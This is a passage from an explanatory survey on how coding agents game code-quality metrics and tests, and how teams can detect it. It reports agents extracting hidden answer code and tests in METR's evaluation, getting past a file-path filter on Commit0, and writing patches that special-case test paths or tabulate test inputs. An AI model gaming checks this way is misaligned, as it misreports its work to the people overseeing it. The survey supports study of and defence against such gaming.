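Access to hidden material can also spoil studies of other questions. Chapados and colleagues excluded some runs because agents on Commit0 routinely got past a file-path filter to reach such material. Stricter isolation on their other two benchmarks blocked every attempt.

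The largest effect on a published measurement is probably the one that METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in June with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In some tasks the model had extracted hidden source code with the expected answer, or found out about hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

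| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness, but says prompts and task wording can affect the rate. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

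### How training on tests can teach this

When training rewards every attempt that passes a task's tests, a special case that passes earns the same reward as a proper fix. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are correct and $q$ the share that pass with a special case. The share of rewarded attempts that are special cases is then

$$\frac{q}{p+q}$$

If 10% of attempts are correct and 5% special-case the tests, a third of the rewarded attempts are special-cased. On a harder task, where only 1% are correct and 5% still special-case the tests, the share rises to five in six. Training that rewards both kinds of attempt could therefore reinforce special-casing most strongly on the tasks that a model can't yet solve.

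Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often tests accept wrong patches. Rajan asked models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench tasks, then ran each patch and compared its behaviour with that of the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, so the rate depends on the attacking model as well as the tests. Both models could see part of the reference fix, which a model in training could not. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0%.

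Those rates describe what the tests allow when a model is trying to write a wrong patch. To see what had earned a reward in practice, Rajan examined the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model trained on 5,016 agent runs that had passed their tests. In a sample of 873 runs, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the reference fix on an input that the bug report described. Most of these differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering, but a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. That figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined this review with a second model's, and no person labelled the cases.

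One of the wrong patches checked for the exact path used in the test, similar to the £30 special case above. Another recognised the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table. Others look more like ordinary incomplete work, such as a registry that loaded only 400 of its 589 entries, but they got the same test scores as the first two.

The share was smaller in a newer collection from NVIDIA, where Rajan found 9 wrong fixes among 384 rewarded runs (2.3%). The share was 0.9% among 1,344 passing patches by leading models on the DeepSWE leaderboard. Both figures are lower bounds, but they suggest that agents exploit weak tests far less often than an attacker can.

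Rajan doesn't claim that bad examples at these rates make a model game more. The audit cites earlier research in which models learned reward hacking in real coding environments and then misbehaved in other ways, so there is evidence for the mechanism. However, it also cites a preregistered training experiment on short Python problems, in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on problems held back from training. Weak tests can probably teach a model to game, but it's still unclear how many bad examples that takes.

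## How can a real improvement be told from a higher score?

People want maintainable code because they expect to change it later, so the most direct way to check an edit is to attempt a later change. Suppose two copies of the delivery program both meet the complexity limit, but one has the useful `handling_fee` extraction and the other has the pointless split into `shipping_part_two`. Someone asks the same agent to add a surcharge on refrigerated goods to each copy, then runs the same tests on the results. If the agent succeeds more often on one copy over many such requests, or needs less work, that copy is easier to change, whatever its score.

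Several teams have run similar experiments. None of the experiments started with code that an agent had edited to raise a score, so they test the metrics and the method more than gaming itself.

### Building on an agent's code

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), Patel, Hou and colleagues at New York University and Carnegie Mellon University had agents do the same task on top of agent-written and human-written code. They used coding benchmarks in which each task is a real issue from a project's history. They emptied the functions that the issue concerned, keeping the names and arguments, and asked an agent to fill them in. This gave two versions of the program, one with the developers' functions and one with the agent's. Both passed the existing tests, and neither yet solved the issue. An agent then tried to solve the issue in each version, and the researchers checked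 the result with the benchmark's own tests.

The published percentages work out to these totals for the 406 tasks that all four models had in common:

| | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −9.6 points |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 | 191 | −6.2 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −6.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0 |

The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM on SWE-Bench Pro, where tasks need longer edits across several files. Of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, 12 showed a drop, three a gain and one a tie. Some of these figures rest on very few tasks. GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench, for example, is a difference of two tasks out of 16. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, a conference abstract for what appears to be the same study, says that agent code "consistently" led to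 more failures, which is too strong for GPT-5.

Some of the outcomes were also due to luck, because each model attempted each task only once per version. In 454 cases, the agent solved the issue in one version but not the other. The version it solved was the one with human code in 64% of those cases and the one with the agent's code in the rest.

Patel and colleagues then checked whether standard metrics could predict which version would win. For 405 of these cases, they calculated how the two versions differed in cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and lines of code, and put the differences into a logistic regression with several other measures. None of the four differences in the starting code helped predict the winner, with odds ratios from 0.92 to 1.03, where 1 means no association. The whole regression had a McFadden $R^2$ of 0.069, where 0 means that it fits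 no better than a model with no predictors.

Structure may still matter more than this suggests. Complexity and line count usually rise together, which makes their separate effects hard to detect, and the interval for complexity (0.53 to 1.61) is consistent with a sizeable effect in either direction. But lower complexity did not reliably predict that the next task would go well.

A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code checks its inputs or handles errors. Suppose the developers and the agent each wrote one of these lines:

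```python
rate = RATES[order.country]           # developers
rate = RATES.get(order.country, 5)    # agent
```

If the shop doesn't deliver to a country, the developers' line stops with an error, while the agent's line charges £5. The two lines have the same complexity, and the existing tests may never try such a country, but a later task that relies on the error will fail on the agent's version. When the agent had made a change of this kind, the odds that the later task was solved only on the human version were 1.83 times as high (1.15 to 2.92). A language model labelled these changes, and a second model's labels gave a ratio of 1.70. A model that traced the failures to their causes linked about a fifth of them directly to such a change.

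### Do the metrics predict easier work?

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, compared cleaner and messier versions of six repositories, keeping each repository's behaviour fixed. Both work at Sonar and defined cleanliness by the warnings from their company's own checker. They used agents to create the second version of each repository. In three, the agents made clean code worse by copying logic, merging helpers into their callers and adding dead code, and in the other three they cleaned up messy code. The messier versions had between 3.6 and 53 times as many warnings as the cleaner ones.

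Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on the cleaner version of the code and ten times on the messier one. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner version and 92.1% on the messier one, so thousands of extra warnings made almost no difference to the pass rate. But the agent worked more efficiently on the cleaner version, using 7.1% fewer input tokens and returning to files it had already edited 34% less often.

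The saving was uneven. Six tasks were controls, set in code that was the same in both versions. On the other 27, the agent used fewer input tokens on the cleaner version in 16 and more in 11. Tasks that crossed several modules took 10.7% fewer input tokens on clean code, but tasks aimed at very complex functions took 1.8% more. Trivedi and Schmitt attribute the increase to the clean-up having spread the complexity over more functions without removing it.

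Two of their tasks resemble the contrast between `handling_fee` and the pointless split. In BCEL, a library for Java bytecode, the cleaning agent had replaced two methods of several hundred lines with short ones that each call about ten named helpers. The next agent could search for the helper it needed, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. In Genie, a service that launches computing jobs, the cleaning agent had extracted helpers around the launch code but left the main logic as it was, and the next agent used 8% more input tokens. The BCEL result is fairly convincing, but the Genie result could be chance, because across ten runs on the same task and code, the highest token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest.

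Gullstrand Heander and colleagues at Lund University, one of whom (Borg) also works at CodeScene, measured how the number of tokens used in code review varied with CodeHealth. Four agents reviewed each of 465 pull requests that other agents had written, and a fifth agent applied the fixes. The researchers preregistered the analysis after some reviews had already run, but they say that nobody had looked at the results. Among pull requests of the same size, each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5 to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model.

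Unhealthy files were also far longer, with a median of 2,146 lines compared with 128 for healthy files. When the researchers added file length to the analysis, the association between CodeHealth and token use disappeared for all three models. They argue that poor design increases token use by making files longer, since splitting a long file removes several smells at once. But line count alone may have predicted token use just as well, and the data can't settle which explanation is right. Either way, the study gives no reason to expect that an edit will reduce token use if it raises the score without shortening the file, and the researchers say much the same.

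The evidence on defects comes from CodeScene too. Borg's *CodeHealth as a Prerequisite and Compass for Coding Agents* reports that healthy code has on average 15 times fewer defects and that developers add features to it twice as fast. Both figures come from *Code Red*, which Borg co-wrote and which compared files in 39 commercial codebases. File length may explain part of the gap in defects, because a longer file has more room for bugs. A comparison of existing files also can't show what happens when an agent raises a file's score. Testing that would take an experiment in which agents raised the scores of some files and left similar files alone, and researchers counted the defects in both groups over the following months.

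### When two metrics disagree

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks, each starting from an old version of a Python project and ending at a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits newer. The agents had up to 20 rounds to reach the later version. The study then compared the agents' code with the developers' code on the tasks that each model had solved. Of the 20 models, 15 did better than the developers on the Pylint score, but all 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index.

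Judging by Pylint alone, most models write cleaner code than people. The researchers conclude that models have learned surface conventions, such as naming and line length, better than they have learned structure. That may well be right, but the Maintainability Index is a poor test of it, because van Deursen's objection that the index mostly tracks size applies here too. The comparison included no human readers, so the disagreement between the metrics is a good reason to look at the code but doesn't settle which metric to believe.

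Their main measure, EvoScore, avoids static metrics. After each round $i$, it takes the share $a_i$ of the missing tests that the code now passes. If 40 tests pass at the start and 100 pass in the developers' version, code that passes 70 gets 0.5. Code that passes fewer tests than at the start gets a negative value. EvoScore is a weighted average over $N$ rounds:

$$e = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^i a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^i}$$

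With $\gamma$ above 1, later rounds count for more, on the reasoning that an agent that writes bad code early will struggle with it later. If one agent scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 over three rounds and another scores 0.6 every time, both average 0.60 when $\gamma = 1$. When $\gamma = 2$, the improving agent gets 0.77 and the steady one still gets 0.60.

This is the next-change test without a comparison group, so a model's results in late rounds may reflect its ability rather than how easy its code is to extend. A strong model, for example, may do well despite its own messy code. Patel and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same model both versions.

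### Comparing with refactorings that people chose

Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTaste*, used developers' own decisions as the standard. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, collected 100 large refactorings from open-source projects, which changed 92 files on average. For each one, a model wrote about 80 rules that match patterns in the code. Most of the rules describe a pattern that the developers removed, and the rest describe one that they introduced. The agents under test never saw the rules. Their score, called alignment, puts the rules behind a gate:

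$$\text{alignment} = \text{PASS} \times \frac{\text{rules satisfied}}{\text{all rules}}$$

PASS is 1 if the project's tests do about as well as they did on the developers' versions and 0 otherwise. An agent that satisfies 60 of 80 rules scores 0.75 if PASS is 1 and 0 if it isn't.

With a detailed description of the refactoring, GPT-5.2 reached an average alignment of 69.6%. When the prompt, averaging 38 characters, only named an area to improve, no agent got above 7.9%. Writing a plan first raised GPT-5.2 to 15.1%. It reached 20.6% when it wrote several plans and a judge with access to the answer picked the closest one.

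A codebase can need many refactorings, and 38 characters barely indicate which one to make, so the 7.9% doesn't measure what share of the agents' refactorings were good. An agent that found a better improvement than the developers did would also score badly. But Thillen and colleagues read a sample of the patches and found some that were plainly poor. In one kind of shortcut, the agent added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements. In another, it focused on a typo in a class name and ignored the rest of the code in that area.

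This method works best for spotting gaming when a team has asked for a specific change, such as replacing one library with another everywhere. The rules can then check whether the replacement happened.

### Six checks, in order

Testing every edit by attempting later changes would take too many runs. With as much variation between runs as Trivedi and Schmitt saw, detecting a 10% saving in tokens on a single task would take roughly 125 runs on each version (assuming a log-normal spread and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect). Quicker checks can rule out most of the ways a score can rise without the code improving. The checks here start with whether the program is broken, since tidy structure is no use in a program that gives wrong answers, and end with reading the code, which takes the most time.

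**1. Withheld tests can check behaviour.** A refactoring shouldn't change what the program does, so the original program can supply the right answers. A script runs the old and new versions on the same generated inputs and compares the results. This would catch the agent that dropped the `elif` branch for fragile items, and also a special case written for a visible test. Most of the work is in writing the tests or the input generator, but tests that pass and fail at random also need some care. Thillen and colleagues ran each suite five times on the code before and after the developers' refactoring to measure how much the results varied.

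Tests miss badly structured code that works. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of models and tools on 21 small C++ tasks, each with hidden tests and a hidden check on structure. Of the 483 results, 64 passed every test but failed the structural check. That is about 27% of the results that passed every test. One task was to extend an `add` function to more types of number, and 17 of the 23 combinations wrote a separate copy for each type when one general template would have covered them all. Some programmers would accept four one-line copies, so the 27% depends on what the designers counted as good structure.

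**2. One check is to score the code with a metric the agent didn't see.** If the agent's target was a complexity limit, the total number of branches and the amount of duplicated code are good choices, and both take seconds to compute. They expose edits that satisfy one formula and do little else, as in the runs where Chapados and colleagues found that erosion halved while the branch count hardly changed.

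Results from Claude Code show why the second metric is useful. Borg reports that Claude, when guided by CodeHealth, removed every smell from 52% of the Python files, compared with 5.7% without it. About 95% of the files still passed their tests, a much higher rate than Hagatulah and colleagues got from a smaller model. But CodeHealth was again used both to guide the changes and to measure them, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement would also appear on a different metric.

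A second metric helps little if it misses the same problems as the first. Cognitive complexity is a weak check on cyclomatic complexity, for example, because both count only control flow. The second metric also stops being useful once people start adjusting prompts to improve its score.

**3. Evaluations should report each component separately.** A combined score can hide new problems that replace old ones, like the long argument lists that appeared as long methods went away in Hagatulah and colleagues' smell counts. It can also hide what kind of problem an agent has. In CodeTaste, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini satisfied 70.4% of the rules when it had detailed instructions, but its code passed the tests in only 47% of tasks, and its alignment score was 34.4%. An agent that never broke a test but satisfied only a third of the rules would get almost the same alignment score, even though it would need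 to get better at following the rules rather than at passing the tests.

Averages over files also need to be broken down, because they can hide rises and falls. In the pull-request study, the median change in CodeHealth after the fixing agent had finished was exactly zero for all three models. But with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the score fell in 158 pull requests and rose in 94.

The tool has usually calculated the components already, so this check only requires reading them. The check can't reveal a fault that no component measures. With a dozen components, one or two will probably get worse by chance, so it helps to decide beforehand which ones matter.

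**4. Compare with a run that had the instructions but no score.** Chapados and colleagues included a reminder group for this purpose, and it showed that most of the fall in Haiku's erosion came from the instructions. The comparison is most useful together with the withheld measures. If the run with a score has a better score but the withheld measures are the same in both runs, the agent has probably raised the score without improving the code.

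The check can't be used to judge any single edit, and it misses faults that both runs share. It at least doubles the cost of running the agent, and one pair of runs is rarely enough.

**5. A reviewer can undo the suspected trick and rescore the code.** Suppose a file had 12 linter warnings before the agent worked on it and has 3 now. The reviewer deletes the comments that silence warnings, runs the linter again and gets 9. Six of the nine warnings that disappeared are still in the code and need checking. Restoring the checker's original settings or the original test files works the same way. For split functions, the equivalent is inlining, as Chapados and colleagues did.

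Trivedi and Schmitt ran a similar check on their own result. The cleaner and messier versions differed in their comments as well as their code, so the lower token use might have come from the comments. They evened out the comments in four of the six pairs, removed the markers that silence warnings, and ran the tasks again. In the two pairs where the comments had differed most, agents went from using about 1% more input tokens on the cleaner version than on the messier one to using 18.0% and 8.5% fewer. In the other two, the result hardly changed. The reduction therefore didn't depend on the comments, but the researchers warn against reading much into its size because the clean-up took a lot of manual work and the runs varied widely.

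Deleting comments or restoring a settings file takes minutes, while inlining functions needs a special tool. The check works only for tricks that somebody has thought of. It can also undo good edits along with bad ones, as inlining does with `handling_fee`.

**6. Reading a sample of the edits** can reveal misleading helper names, arbitrary splits and compatibility layers that exist only to avoid work. The reader shouldn't know the score, which could sway the judgement. Half the sample might be the edits that raised the score most, where gaming would have had the most effect, and the other half should be chosen at random.

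A small sample can miss a rare trick. If 5% of edits are gamed, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. A sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Reading 59 edits properly takes a programmer a day or more, and two programmers may disagree about some of them.

A language model can read far more edits than a person can, but these experiments did not measure how accurately one can identify a real improvement. The judge in *Chasing the Public Score* agreed with the human majority in 92% of sampled rounds about whether an agent had exploited the labels. However, copied answers are obvious in a script, while a pointless split in the code is hard to tell from a useful one. Thillen and colleagues gave a model a task closer to judging design, which was to decide which of their rules imposed an arbitrary choice on the agent. A human expert agreed with 80%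 of its decisions on a small sample.

Even a judge with 92% accuracy would leave people many edits to check. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits are gamed and the judge is right about 92% of both the gamed and the honest ones. It would flag 46 gamed edits and 76 honest ones, so about 62% of the flagged edits would be honest.

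## How should a quality target for an editing agent be written?

Checking edits one at a time is slow, so it helps to start with a target that is hard to meet with bad edits. How hard it is depends partly on how the target treats an edit that improves one measure and harms another.

### Combining three scores

Suppose a tool scores a program from 0 to 1 on complexity, duplication and coupling, where a higher score is always better. An agent could make one of three edits. Edit A simplifies a long function. Edit B removes nearly all the complexity by scattering the logic across modules that depend heavily on each other. Edit C moves a surcharge calculation duplicated in two modules into a shared module.

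| | Complexity | Duplication | Coupling | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.60 |
| Edit A | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.750 | 0.749 | 0.70 |
| Edit B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.767 | 0.737 | 0.50 |
| Edit C | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.65 |

The plain average prefers B to A, because B's gain in complexity more than pays for its loss in coupling. The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so a low score pulls it down further, and it prefers A:

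$$\sqrt[3]{0.75 \times 0.70 \times 0.80} = 0.749 \qquad \sqrt[3]{1.00 \times 0.80 \times 0.50} = 0.737$$

But B still beats the original, so an agent that found only B would earn a higher score. If B's coupling were 0.53 instead of 0.50, B would beat A as well. The geometric mean makes this kind of trade less rewarding but doesn't rule it out.

A also scores higher than B under the minimum, and B scores lower than the original. But the minimum depends only on the lowest score, so while complexity is at 0.60, removing every duplicate in the program does not raise it. Using the minimum also means treating 0.60 for complexity as worse than 0.70 for duplication, which depends on how somebody chose the two scales.

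A rule that no component of the score may fall accepts A and rejects B. It also rejects C, although C is a good refactoring. The coupling score drops slightly in C because both modules depend on the new one, but anyone who changes the surcharge now has to edit one place instead of two.

Allowing each component to fall by up to 0.05 would accept C and still reject B. The team then has to measure every edit against the same starting version. If it compares each edit only with the previous one, six edits that each lower the coupling score by 0.05 will take it from 0.80 to 0.50, the same score B would have produced.

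A team can also set a separate limit for each score instead of combining them. With a limit of 0.70 on all three, A is finished, C needs a little more work on complexity, and B fails on coupling. The refactoring tasks in *SWE Atlas* use separate requirements in a similar way. The code must pass the tests, and a judge model also checks that the agent achieved the refactoring's goals, removed old definitions and unused imports, and avoided a list of bad patterns. Every requirement is compulsory, so tidy imports can't make up for a broken interface.

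No experiment seems to have compared these rules on a coding agent, so the case for separate limits rests on the arithmetic.

### What instructions and feedback achieve

The simplest target is an instruction to write maintainable code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of model-written code, then reran ten techniques under the same conditions. A language model screened the studies and extracted their results, and Kadam checked its decisions. Only 70 of the studies had measured any quality other than correctness and the one they were trying to improve.

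Many techniques call the model several times, so comparing them with a single attempt is unfair. Kadam therefore compared them with *best-of-four*, in which the model writes four solutions and a program discards those that fail the visible tests, then picks the one with the fewest weighted warnings. In the *analyzer loop*, the model receives up to three warnings per round and revises its code. The program keeps a revision only if it passes the visible tests and has fewer warnings.

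The table shows maintainability issues per 1,000 lines and a judge model's rating of the code from 1 to 5:

| | Issues, one attempt | Issues, analyzer loop | Issues, best-of-four | Rating, one attempt | Rating, analyzer loop | Rating, best-of-four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 4.30 | 4.53 | 4.73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 11.3 | 21.8 | 3.55 | 3.75 | 3.92 |
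| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 10.2 | 19.2 | 3.74 | 3.94 | 4.48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 10.8 | 20.7 | 3.96 | 3.84 | 4.27 |

The analyzer loop removed more than 60% of the issues on every model, but the judge preferred the best-of-four code every time, and cognitive complexity was about the same for both. The loop fixed the problems its tools reported but improved little on measures the tools didn't compute. Human raters saw even less difference, scoring the loop's code 0.14 points below best-of-four, which is within the margin of error.

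With a single attempt, a general request for quality raised the number of issues on all four models by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines, and the code got 9 to 14% longer. Orlanski and colleagues had better results with a prompt that listed specific wasteful patterns, which lowered erosion by a third or more. The two experiments used different tasks and measures, but it seems plausible that a list of patterns gives a model more to act on than a general request does.

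Most of Kadam's tasks asked for short new functions, so the results may not carry over to an agent that edits an existing project. The quality measures also cover programs that gave wrong answers, and Kadam and a colleague did the rating themselves. Still, anyone planning an elaborate feedback loop should first try running the agent four times and picking the best result that passes the tests.

### Correctness as a gate

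Without a gate, an empty program can get a perfect quality score. Kadam's review cites a case in which effectively empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index and had no code smells. In another, a model trained only on a quality reward learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments.

The review found that loops driven by a code checker kept programs working mainly when the loops also used tests or a similar fitness check to reject bad revisions. In the best example, by Blyth and colleagues, GPT-4o revised code after seeing a few warnings marked in the text. The system rejected any revision that worsened the code's score, and failing a test set the score to minus infinity. Over ten rounds, the share of programs with security warnings fell from 45% to 13%, while the share that worked rose from 37% to 47%.

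The gate has to run the program, because a checker that only reads the code can miss that something has been removed. In one experiment that Kadam cites, adding a gate based on static analysis raised the rate of hidden degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%. The checker's rules didn't detect when the model removed defensive code.

A gate that runs tests catches only the failures those tests cover. Kadam's analyzer loop had such a gate, yet with three of the four models it scored 5 to 10 points lower than a single attempt on the hidden tests of HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. The drop did not appear on newer contest problems, so it may be specific to HumanEval+. But on DeepSWE, whose tasks come from real repositories, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75% of the tasks in one run and 66% with the loop.

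The main drawbacks of a test gate are the work of writing tests for code that has few and the time needed to run them. If a refactoring deliberately changes an interface, the gate also blocks it until somebody updates the tests.

### Named problems with locations

An agent told to "raise this file from 7.2 to 9" has to guess what is wrong. Reporting that `shipping` has a complexity of 14 at line 40 gives it a specific problem to work on.

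The clearest comparison comes from work on speed. Kadam describes EffiLearner, a technique that gives a model feedback on how its program performed. CodeLlama-70B made its programs 52% slower when given only the total time and memory, but 10% faster when given measurements for each line. The model is old and speed isn't maintainability, but both sets of feedback came from the same kind of measurement and differed mainly in detail.

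When the agent in Hagatulah and colleagues' experiment received the type, severity and location of each code smell, it switched from renaming variables to extracting methods. It also changed fewer lines than the unguided agent, with a median of 103 versus 139 in Java. The experiment can't show how much of either change came from giving the agent the locations.

Detailed reports use more tokens, and an agent that works through a list may create problems that aren't on it, such as the long argument lists in that experiment. Kadam's limit of three warnings per round is a reasonable starting point, but nobody seems to have tested it against a higher limit.

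### Limits, stopping and size

An agent told to minimise complexity always has something left to do, even after the useful edits run out. If the target is instead a complexity limit of 10 per function, the agent has no reason to change a function that is already at 8.

The evidence for limits is indirect. In Kadam's experiment, choosing from more samples kept lowering the number of warnings for both Gemma models, but the chosen programs passed fewer hidden tests on HumanEval+. Chapados and colleagues showed that agents reliably meet a complexity limit, but did not compare them with agents told to make complexity as low as possible.

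Gullstrand Heander and colleagues propose blocking a merge if it lowers the CodeHealth of the files it touches or leaves them below an agreed target. This spreads the work over time, because developers improve files when they have a reason to open them. But a firm limit encourages splitting code awkwardly to score just above it, so the target should allow exceptions for algorithms like the checksum function.

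The target should also specify when the agent should give up. *The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of agents with impossible tasks, argues that persistence is a central precursor of gaming, because an agent that carries on after the legitimate routes run out can end up searching for loopholes. Kadam cites an experiment in which GPT-4o repeatedly "improved" ten secure programs, and critical vulnerabilities had risen by 38% after five rounds. The results of Jiang and colleagues also favour stopping early. One workable rule is to stop after two attempts that don't reduce the list. This would occasionally stop an agent one attempt too early, but that seems a minor drawback.

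A cap on changed lines keeps an edit small enough for someone to review, but no experiment tested one, and it is easy to set too low. A cap of 100 would have blocked about half of the guided Java edits in Hagatulah and colleagues' study, where the median edit changed 103 lines and files averaged 167. It would also rule out the large refactorings in CodeTaste. It is sensible to make the agent stop and propose a plan when it needs to exceed the cap. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues recommend submitting a refactoring as its own documented change, which makes an accidental change in behaviour easier to spot.

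### Protected files and withheld measures

An agent that can edit the tests or the checker's settings can meet any target that depends on them. An instruction to leave them alone helps, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) gave agents 30 impossible tasks and added a description of the intended behaviour to the system prompt. This reduced gaming about as much as several methods that alter a model's internal activations, but adding one adversarial sentence to the user's message reversed most of the reduction.

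File permissions don't have that weakness. A team can make the tests and settings read-only, or restore the originals before it scores the result. As the impossible tests showed, this doesn't stop an agent from writing special cases into the program. It also keeps the agent from correcting a wrong test or turning off a false warning, so the agent needs a way to report these.

Special cases are one reason to withhold a measure until the final check. Kadam's results give another, since anyone who looked only at warning counts would have picked the analyzer loop over best-of-four. Kadam recommends withholding at least one measure for each quality that matters.

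Tests may not be the best choice for every check on an agent's work. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking in long coding tasks, cites earlier work in which judge models detected gaming better than withheld tests did. People find problems that both miss. In a user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL, a widely used security checker.

The main cost is upkeep, since the team needs a new measure once people start tuning prompts to the old one.

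### The end state, and very poor code

It is better to judge the version the agent submits than each step along the way, because scores sometimes dipped partway through a useful refactoring in experiments by Hagatulah and colleagues and by Archibald and Thijssen.

Blyth and colleagues' loop is a partial counterexample, since it checked every revision and did well. But it allowed revisions that left the score unchanged, and its programs were short snippets in which a single revision could finish a repair. On larger edits, an agent judged only at the end may run out of time halfway through. To guard against this, the harness can save each version that passes the tests and fall back on the latest one.

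Guidance helped least on the worst files in Hagatulah and colleagues' experiment. The researchers suggest that developers or more cautious tools first improve such files to a level the agent can handle.

This is sensible advice, but nobody has tested it. It also leaves people to do the hardest part themselves, in the files where they would most like help. An easier first step might be to have someone write tests for the file, because the damage there came mostly from broken behaviour.

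### A feature built at Thoughtworks

All these rules depend on someone being able to say in advance what a bad edit looks like. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) gives an example where that would have been difficult. Doernenburg, a developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, used agents to add GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether software builds have succeeded.

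Some requests to GitLab need an access token and others don't. In Swift, the type `String?` means a string that may be missing, and the existing code used it for tokens. The agent declared the token in its new functions as plain `String`, which can't be missing, and a later step failed to compile. Doernenburg pasted in the error message. The agent's fix was to pass an empty string whenever there was no token:

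```swift
token: apiToken ?? ""
```

This compiled and mostly worked. But an empty string now meant "no token", which the rest of the program didn't expect, and every call needed the same addition. The right fix was to add one question mark to the function's declaration.

No complexity limit would have pointed to that question mark, but a preference for small changes might have, since the better fix was also shorter. Elsewhere, the agent copied the code for building web addresses instead of calling the existing functions, which a duplication check could detect. It also proposed a cache that the program didn't need, and only someone who knew the program could tell.

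Doernenburg calls this an anecdote, and it involved Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Sonnet 4.5 needed less correction than 3.5. Doernenburg concludes that agents tend to add technical debt unless an experienced developer watches them closely.

Another article from the same series, *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), recommends surrounding an agent with guides, which steer it beforehand, and sensors, which let it correct itself before a person sees the result. It defines maintainable code as code that is easy and low-risk to change over time. That definition is worth including in the target if telling an agent the purpose of a number makes any difference.

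### Explaining the number or hiding its formula

Giving the agent a general reason to care about quality doesn't seem to help much. Deaconu and colleagues added different kinds of persuasion to coding prompts for five open-weight models. One kind was an explanation that the task was critical for the system's stability and would reduce later maintenance. Neither this nor any other kind had a significant overall effect on the Maintainability Index, complexity or Pylint score. On one of the two benchmarks, threats made the code correct less often and led to more security warnings.

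But those prompts explained why the task mattered, not what a score stood for, and the models had no score to game. A purpose is more likely to help when it tells the agent which option to choose, as the rule about contradictory tests did for Ozer and Nti's agents. The equivalent here would be "The limit is there to make this code easier to change. If meeting it would make the code harder to change, leave it unmet and say so." Nobody has tested such an instruction with a code-quality score. It is easy to add, but it gives the agent an excuse to skip difficult work.

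The opposite approach is to hide the formula from the model. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a test in which models search a story for clues, doesn't tell them how many points each clue or mistake is worth. The paper argues that a model with the full scoring table might manage its risks instead of reasoning about the story. It publishes the table for readers but doesn't measure whether hiding it from models makes a difference.

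Hiding how a code-quality score is calculated would probably achieve little. Textbooks explain common metrics such as cyclomatic complexity, and an agent that can rescore a file after each edit can find out which changes affect the score. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell the agent which problems to fix, such as a long argument list. It seems better to tell the agent which limits to meet and check its work with a different measure that it can't see.

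### A sample specification

A long list of rules can be counterproductive. Kadam cites a benchmark in which almost every model, given five requirements at once, produced next to no solutions that were both correct and compliant. The harness should therefore enforce as many of the rules as it can, including the tests, the protected files and the cap. Standing rules can go in a project file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026) describes as a common way to give agents lasting instructions. The list of problems should go in the request itself.

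This version is for the delivery program. "Experiment" means that experiments support the main idea of the line, "partial" means that the evidence is indirect or covers only part of the line, and "judgement" means that nobody has tested it. Nobody has tested the exact numbers or the combination of lines.

| | Instruction | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make this code easier and safer to change, without changing what it does. If a limit conflicts with that, leave it unmet and explain why. | Judgement |
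| 2 | The program must build and pass every test. Otherwise no improvement counts. | Experiment |
| 3 | Fix the problems listed below, each given with its file and line, at most three at a time. | Partial: detailed reports help, but the number is a guess |
| 4 | Bring each listed function to a complexity of 10 or less, then leave it alone. Ask for an exception if an algorithm needs more. | Partial: agents meet limits, but nobody has compared this with maximising |
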